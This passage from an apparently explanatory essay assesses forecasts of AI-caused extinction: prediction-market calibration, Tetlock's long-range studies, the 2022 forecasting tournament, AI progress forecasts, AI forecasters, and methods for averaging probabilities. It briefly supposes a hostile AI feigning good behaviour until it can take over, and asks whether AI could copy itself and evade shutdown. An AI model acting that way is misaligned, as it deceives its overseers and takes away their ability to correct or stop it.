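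Whether people seem to have overestimated unlikely events therefore depends on the counting method, even with data from more than half a million markets. It also depends on the subject. Cheap contracts on politics lost 16% or 46%, depending on the method, while those on sport gained under both methods, though the gains weren't statistically clear. If accuracy with small probabilities doesn't carry over from politics to sport, an official has little reason to expect it to carry over to extinction. Traders also have motives that forecasters on a panel don't, since some may buy cheap contracts as they would lottery tickets.

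People who aren't used to small probabilities may not have a stable opinion to measure. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the Institute first told people from the same sample the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

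At least one answer in each pair must be far off. Practised forecasters may be less easily swayed, but in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* the Institute itself listed better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts as a topic for future research.

### Forecasts over decades

Testing forecasts by waiting for their deadlines is slow, but a few researchers have done it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old long-range forecasts in 2019 and found that many were too vague to score. Others were precise but hard to check, for instance because nobody was still collecting reliable data on the subject.

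*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used better data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The outcomes of all these questions were known by 2022.

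On nuclear proliferation, experts beat both the other forecasters and a rule that predicted the average rate of change. The experts' average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. When experts gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On border changes, experts scored 0.097, slightly worse than the others' 0.092. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but tended to underestimate border changes, so the study doesn't support a simple rule for correcting long-range forecasts.

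This is evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. The events also weren't very rare. Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions resolved "yes".

The study also can't show whether anyone was good at estimating small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who thought the probability was 4% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million.

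The closest question to extinction was whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave this an average chance of 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. It didn't happen, so the experts scored better, with an average logarithmic score of −0.09 against −0.21. A nuclear war in the first ten years would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts −3.21 and the others −2.63. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the same will happen to top forecasters whenever a disaster occurs that they dismissed more than the public did.

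For the next 100 years, the experts gave a probability of 40% and the others 42%, so even an official who completely trusted the experts' record would have learned almost nothing from it about the risk up to 2097. Short-range records would be similarly unhelpful to her on AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on the 2022 tournament's early questions and beliefs about existential risk.

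One way to avoid the wait is to check whether forecasts for different periods fit together. If the risk stays constant, 10% over five years implies about 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their figures too slowly for longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the right pattern, so consistent forecasters might also be accurate ones. However, the effect of expertise on consistency wasn't statistically significant, and a forecaster can be consistent and still badly misjudge the risk.

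### What smaller disasters could show

Smaller disasters leave survivors, and some kinds happen often enough to count. In the best case, researchers could find a pattern in the smaller ones and extend it to the largest. titotal tried this with terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths followed a power law, meaning that attacks became rarer at a steady rate as they became deadlier. Extending this pattern to an attack that killed everyone, titotal got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years.

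titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The data cover a thousandfold range of deaths, and the line has to continue over a further range of ten million. A slight downward curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied over the 50 years, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Over so long an extension, the difference between those two slopes changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion. AI has caused far too few deaths for anyone to draw even an unreliable line, and those deaths involved much weaker systems than the ones people fear.

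Counting near misses has a similar problem. The AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports, and none describes an incident that caused extinction. By the 3/*p* rule, the chance that an incident causes extinction is probably below 0.2%. This isn't reassuring, because at 0.2% each, another 1,600 incidents would almost certainly cause extinction. The calculation also isn't fair, because it includes incidents such as deepfake scams that could not have caused extinction. Only serious losses of control would be comparable, and there have been very few of them.

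Smaller disasters can still test part of a forecast. The risk of extinction from AI is the sum of two parts:

P(extinction) = P(smaller disaster first) × P(extinction if so) + P(extinction without warning)

Observers can check the first term, the probability of a smaller disaster. LEAP's experts put the probability of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 at 62% and of one that kills a tenth of humanity at 2%. Another forecaster might agree on the 62% but give the larger disaster only 0.002%. If the smaller disaster happened and the larger one didn't, the two forecasts would score almost the same, although they differ by a factor of a thousand on the risk that matters most.

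How much we can learn from the smaller disasters therefore depends on how a forecaster expects extinction to happen. The worried person in Hickman's example gave an AI-enabled attack on the power grid an 80% chance, and would have to explain herself if it never happened. But someone who expects a hostile AI to behave well until it is strong enough to take over puts most of the risk in the last term. Even decades without a serious accident would give her little reason to lower her estimate.

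## What forecasters' record on AI says about their long-range numbers

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but many people who make them have also predicted AI's test scores, revenues and mathematical discoveries. Some of those predictions can now be checked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Those 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

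### The first results from the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

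Both groups were badly surprised by AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
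| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, an official could multiply these ratios to see how strongly the results favour the experts' view of AI progress:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

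If the four questions are treated as separate, the results would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single question, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

The experts may also have been right partly because specialists expect a lot from their own technology. Climate experts were more hopeful than superforecasters about green technology, and less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

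Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. It may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. Neither algorithm helps with forecasting extinction, because "no change" gives a probability of zero and there is no trend to extend.

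The correlations between participants' accuracy and their level of worry were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

However, this doesn't rule out a link. With 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck also plays a large part in anyone's score on 38 questions. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as 0.15. The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices, so they don't show whether the people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried about AI.

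### Forecasts of AI since 2022

Later forecasts of AI were often too low as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

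Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter, had made for the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked *AI 2027*, a scenario that their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, had published in April 2025. In that scenario, AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent, all in 2027.

| Question | Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
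|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Epoch AI's respondents | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| The same | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | Epoch AI's respondents | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | Epoch AI's respondents | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
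| The same | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the latest rate | Epoch AI's respondents | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the latest rate | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | Epoch AI's respondents | 2% by the end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

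*AI 2027* is the main exception to Todd's pattern. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The scenario has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027. It would arrive in mid-2029 at 65% of that pace and in late 2028 at 75%, though they expect it somewhat later than these dates because they think growth in computing power will slow. The February estimate averages over categories of prediction, while a plain average of the same individual predictions gives 75%.

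These forecasts are less independent than their number suggests. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old and new trends. The new trend continued, so anyone who did the same would have been too low on nearly every test at once. By the end of 2025, Todd had changed his method and his forecasts had become more accurate, so an official shouldn't assume that today's forecasts are too low by as much as the old ones were.

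Epoch AI's respondents forecast AI test scores better than most, and they were also unusually worried. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI becomes able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Within the group, those who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate on test scores as those who expected it later, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer the more dramatic forecasts.

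### The Millennium Prize forecast

Mathematics surprised forecasters most. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for solving each of seven famous problems, and human mathematicians had solved only one. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years.

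Alexander writes that earlier that summer, the top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026. He doesn't link to the forecast or quote the question, and its wording could matter a great deal.

LEAP's version of the question, for example, counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. Under these rules, the September solution can't count before September 2028. The 5% forecast was therefore too high if it used the same rules, since AI had no chance of meeting them in 2026, but much too low if it was only about finding a proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the LEAP panel's median probabilities for 2030 as 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

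Even then, it would be only one miss, and one in 20 events with a 5% probability should happen. The miss is worrying because it fits with so many other underestimates of AI.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the LEAP interview, gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had wondered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, but OpenAI produced a solution about 20 months after the statement. On this question, Hassabis was a better guide than a thousand researchers, despite his stake as a company leader.

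### From faster progress to greater danger

This record is a good reason to give more weight to forecasts that very capable AI will arrive soon. It tells us much less about how dangerous that AI would be. An overall forecast combines both:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid progress) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow progress) × P(catastrophe if slow)

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about both cases in May and June 2026. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow one, it is still only a capable assistant. These are the experts' median probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

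| Deadline | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities, an overall figure of 5% for 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress. This estimate is rough because the figures are medians and progress could fall somewhere in between. Suppose an official concludes from the record that rapid progress is certain. She should then raise the 5% to 10%, but she has no reason to go higher unless she also thinks the experts have misjudged the danger of rapid progress. Even 10% may be too high, because the experts gave these answers after many of the underestimates were known and may already have corrected for them.

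AI models also forecast greater risk when they assume faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked each AIRO model to suppose that the best AI in March 2027 would be more capable than the model expected, at the 75th percentile of its forecast. Their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 then rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

Neither adjustment produces a probability close to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% that everyone will die within a decade. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts put the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at only 5%. So Hubinger and the experts disagree mostly about how dangerous very capable AI would be, and better forecasts of test scores wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

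A few of the forecasts that have resolved concern AI's dangers more directly. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many of them had not expected AI to give non-experts meaningful help with making such weapons. But this was still a forecast about what AI can do, and to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an official also needs to know how many people would try to use that help and how often they would succeed.

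Forecasts of AI's wider effects have not been consistently too low. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The early progress could even be reassuring. A forecaster who thought in 2022 that AI able to win an Olympiad gold medal would probably cause a disaster should worry less about AI at that level, because it has existed since July 2025 without causing one. She could still be right to fear far more capable systems.

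### Whether technical skill carries over to politics

How dangerous AI becomes will depend partly on what governments do. Some of LEAP's more optimistic forecasters expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective laws before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. That is a forecast about politics, and success at predicting test scores may not indicate how good it is.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who have forecast AI well did so mainly by taking trends on graphs seriously, and that this method doesn't work for politics. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. The essay also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological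 blocs, but neither happened. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. In its scenario, China brings its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

These examples come mostly from one forecaster, and they are details in stories, which a writer may include without thinking them likely. But other evidence supports Nardo's point. Epoch AI's respondents predicted several test scores well but overestimated public concern about AI threefold. The nuclear experts in Tetlock's 25-year study beat other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to borders, so skill doesn't always carry over, even between political subjects.

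Forecasters have had some trouble with AI policy too. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't meet the forecast's condition, because Anthropic had already released the models, but the government intervened much earlier than an official relying on the forecast would have expected.

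### Forecasts by AI models

The case for trusting AIRO depends heavily on how well AI models have done on ForecastBench. Half of the comparison uses computer-generated questions based on data about subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The other half uses questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. These questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

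In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. This gives no reason to think they differ in accuracy, though it doesn't prove they are equal. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

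The comparison has weaknesses, several of which the Institute acknowledges. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so AI systems now answer different questions than the humans did, and the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July result, adds that so many AI systems enter that one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a reason to look for flaws, but this flaw is real. If 20 independent systems each had a 5% chance of a lucky win, at least one would win 64% of the time.

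Luck is unlikely to explain everything, though, because AI has also done well against people answering the same questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. He works with a company that makes one of these agents, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. LEAP's forecasters probably underestimated the pace of progress here as well. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human forecasters by 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

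AI models now appear to be about as good as superforecasters at short-range questions. But a system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, whereas AIRO's forecasts run to 2050 and 2100. The Institute is fairly modest about AIRO, writing that the July result gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may be state of the art. The project's page calls automated forecasts "a promising supplement" to asking people. Matching superforecasters is also only reassuring if they are good at the task, and they gave just a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad gold medal that AI went on to win.

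AI may also forecast less well on less common types of questions. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 essay, the Institute found that AI models were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters. AIRO already includes some forecasts that depend on which policies governments adopt.

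Forecasting what a policy would cause is harder still. If governments restrict AI only after a frightening accident, catastrophe might be more likely in worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions reduce the risk. To test whether AI models can distinguish a policy's effects from this kind of correlation, the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point many times to measure its effect. Alexander thinks this could provide preliminary evidence, although the real world is harder to predict than a game.

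Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some of the experts he consulted don't think forecasting AI is a special problem. If he is right, AIRO's models may be weakest on a subject that most of their catastrophe forecasts depend on.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The answers were around 10%, and more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher, and extra reasoning hardly changed the results. The researchers leave open whether the answers reflect any understanding of what AI can do. The models have also learned from much of the same writing, including people's arguments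 about p(doom), so an official shouldn't treat their agreement as 241 independent opinions.

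## Why forecasters disagree and what averaging them does

AI models' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are mostly around 10%, but people who have argued about it for months can still give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. An official who wants one figure from them has to combine their estimates, and the best way to do that depends on why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle the disagreement through debate, first in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and then in a smaller study in 2023.

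### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, answered 59 questions. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, nine on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. "Extinction" meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so it included outcomes in which a few thousand people survived.

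Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the tournament's results. The organisers later mixed the two groups, and in the fourth and last stage teams could also read what another team had written. The organisers gave prizes to people whose written reasons made other participants' forecasts more accurate. For the long-run questions, they rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and together they wrote more than five million words.

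These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, as Hadshar reports them:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Answers also varied widely within each group. For 2100, a quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter said 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters said at least 1%. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

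The two groups agreed much more when they had past records to work from. Alexander (2023) points out in *The Extinction Tournament* that they gave similar answers on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI takeover. Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general.

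### Why months of argument changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Different starting beliefs may be part of the reason. Someone who begins by thinking that new technologies are nearly always overhyped can read the same evidence as everyone else and reasonably stay sceptical. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same beliefs, know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone is rational. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of shared starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

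The organisers offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is a reason to distrust how they formed their forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the sceptics were any more careful.

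Some of the trouble was practical. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* recalled that replies often took more than a week and that their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". By the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that 59 questions left too little time for the few that mattered, such as how suddenly AI might progress from human to superhuman ability. He also met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

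### The 2023 follow-up

A smaller, more focused debate should have worked better if tiredness and thin discussion were to blame. In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The concerned participants were experts the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

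Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found that the debate had little to do with even these shifts. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

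Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Opponents do sometimes change their minds, though. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on various subjects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated.

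The organisers also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as persuasive. For example, a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might give some event a 20% chance, and would lower that risk to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues rate such a question as only 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a question about that informative.

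One of the best cruxes was the one Karger described: whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about AI's economic effects and most advances in its abilities were even weaker cruxes.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had more success finding informative questions. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, used the interviews to write 75 questions, and had eight superforecasters judge them. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and a weak response to them, captured only 6.3% of the information an oracle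 could give. The platforms' question on "human-machine intelligence parity" captured 0.14%. The next few years of news will therefore probably not show officials which side is right.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

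The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. These outcomes are broader than the one they had forecast for 2100. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, since the sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly.

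The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history have to argue from theory. Another thought this was probably true but still sided with the sceptics, on the grounds that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

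A long chain of steps can count against either side, though. The concerned participants described their view as the belief that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If an outcome requires six independent things that are each 90% likely, its chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%, whether that outcome is survival or catastrophe. Distrust of long arguments favours the sceptics only if survival is the default, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

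### Wording and recruitment

Some differences between published figures come from how the question was asked rather than from beliefs about AI. In the tournament's public samples, giving people examples of very rare events and asking for odds instead of percentages cut their median estimate of extinction risk to a tiny fraction of what it was. Nobody has repeated the test on the experts, and an Institute employee expected a smaller effect on people who already had firm views.

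The wording of a question affects specialists' forecasts too. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was 2047 for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every job, although the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. The researchers also gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI than to either outcome through AI of any kind, even though the second category includes the first and so can't be less likely.

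Forecasts depend on who answers as well as on the question. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered a similar question before hearing any speakers. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already, but the slight difference in the question and the large advances in AI between the two surveys may also explain some of the gap.

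Selection affected the tournament too. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. A survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. They may be less concerned because they haven't read the arguments, or they may have skipped the arguments because they weren't concerned. Until someone works out which, the expert opinion an official hears will depend heavily on which experts the official invites.

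### Three ways to combine five forecasts

Suppose five forecasters give AI-caused extinction probabilities of 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is about 12%. Their median is 1%. To get the geometric mean of odds, an analyst turns each probability *p* into odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

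(0.00001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0065, or about 0.6%

The same five people can thus support a figure of 12% or one about twenty times lower. Changing a single answer shows what each rule responds to:

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.2% | 1% | 0.64% |
| Lowest falls from 0.001% to 0.00001% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.26% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.99% |

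The arithmetic mean is right for an official who thinks that one of the five forecasters has the correct probability but has no idea which. She gives each a one in five chance of being correct, so her overall probability is the average. This rule suits decisions about spending, where she wants to know the expected loss. With the invented figures used earlier, preparations cost 10 units and halve the risk of losing 1,000, so they are worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. She would prepare if she used the arithmetic mean, but not if she used either of the other two rules.

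The weakness of this average is that the highest forecasts nearly determine it. The forecaster who said 50% contributes 10 of the average's 12 percentage points, and the average could not fall below 10% even if the other four said 0%. To use this average, the official has to be willing to give that forecaster a fifth of the weight.

The median avoids this problem because one extreme or joking forecaster can't move it far. That makes it good for reporting what a panel thinks and tracking its views over the years. But from a median of 1% she can learn only that half the panel is at or above 1%, and the median would stay the same if the top two forecasters both said 99%. She shouldn't multiply it by the loss from a catastrophe and call the result an expected loss.

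The geometric mean of odds gives a disagreement between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as one between 1% and 10%. This makes sense if the forecasters have seen the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by some random factor. If all five then learn of new evidence that multiplies their odds by ten, the combined odds are also multiplied by exactly ten. With the arithmetic mean, updating each forecast and then averaging gives 31%, but averaging first and then updating gives 58%. Supporters of the arithmetic mean can answer that the new evidence should also raise the official's trust in the forecasters who had expected it. If she adjusts the weights accordingly, she gets 58% either way.

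The geometric mean suits questions that resolve, because researchers can check whether it works. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the Good Judgment Project won a large geopolitical competition partly by fine-tuning how it combined forecasts, and it beat the simple average of the crowd. Researchers can't fine-tune a formula for extinction forecasts this way, because they have no past human extinctions to test it on. The geometric mean also depends heavily on the smallest forecasts, and a single zero makes the result zero. Avital Morris, who worked on the tournament for the Institute, warns that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then exaggerate them. If a forecaster can't tell 0.001% from 0.00001%, an official has little reason to let the difference cut her estimate by more than half.

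All three rules assume that the truth lies somewhere among the forecasters' answers, whereas Dempster's rule treats the forecasts as separate pieces of evidence.

### When averaging cancels errors

Averaging works best when forecasters make unrelated mistakes. If one overestimates the difficulty of controlling AI and another underestimates it, their errors partly cancel out. But if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, adding more forecasters who share it won't remove the error it causes.

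Suppose 30 experts are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, some too high and some too low, and an analyst takes the geometric mean of their odds. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The typical error of the combined figure, measured in powers of ten, is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*) / 30)

With unrelated errors (*r* = 0), this is 0.18, so the combined figure is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.72, a factor of about 5. A million experts with that correlation would be hardly more accurate than 30, and about as accurate as two experts with unrelated errors.

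Forecasters of AI catastrophe often have social ties and views in common. Many of the tournament's experts belonged to one intellectual movement. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other at length, and many of them seem to have suspected that AI was overhyped. In the 2023 study, a change of mind among a group's own peers was one of the most informative events for that group. People may reasonably learn from colleagues they trust, but a panel of people who learn from each other contains fewer independent opinions than it has members.

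Averaging the experts' forecasts with the superforecasters' could improve accuracy more than adding people to either group. One tournament participant suspected that the experts tended to overestimate the risk while the superforecasters tended to underestimate it. If so, averaging would partly cancel their biases. But if both groups underestimated how quickly AI would become powerful, as their forecasts of AI test scores suggest, averaging would not correct that error.

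### Ignoring the numbers or hedging between them

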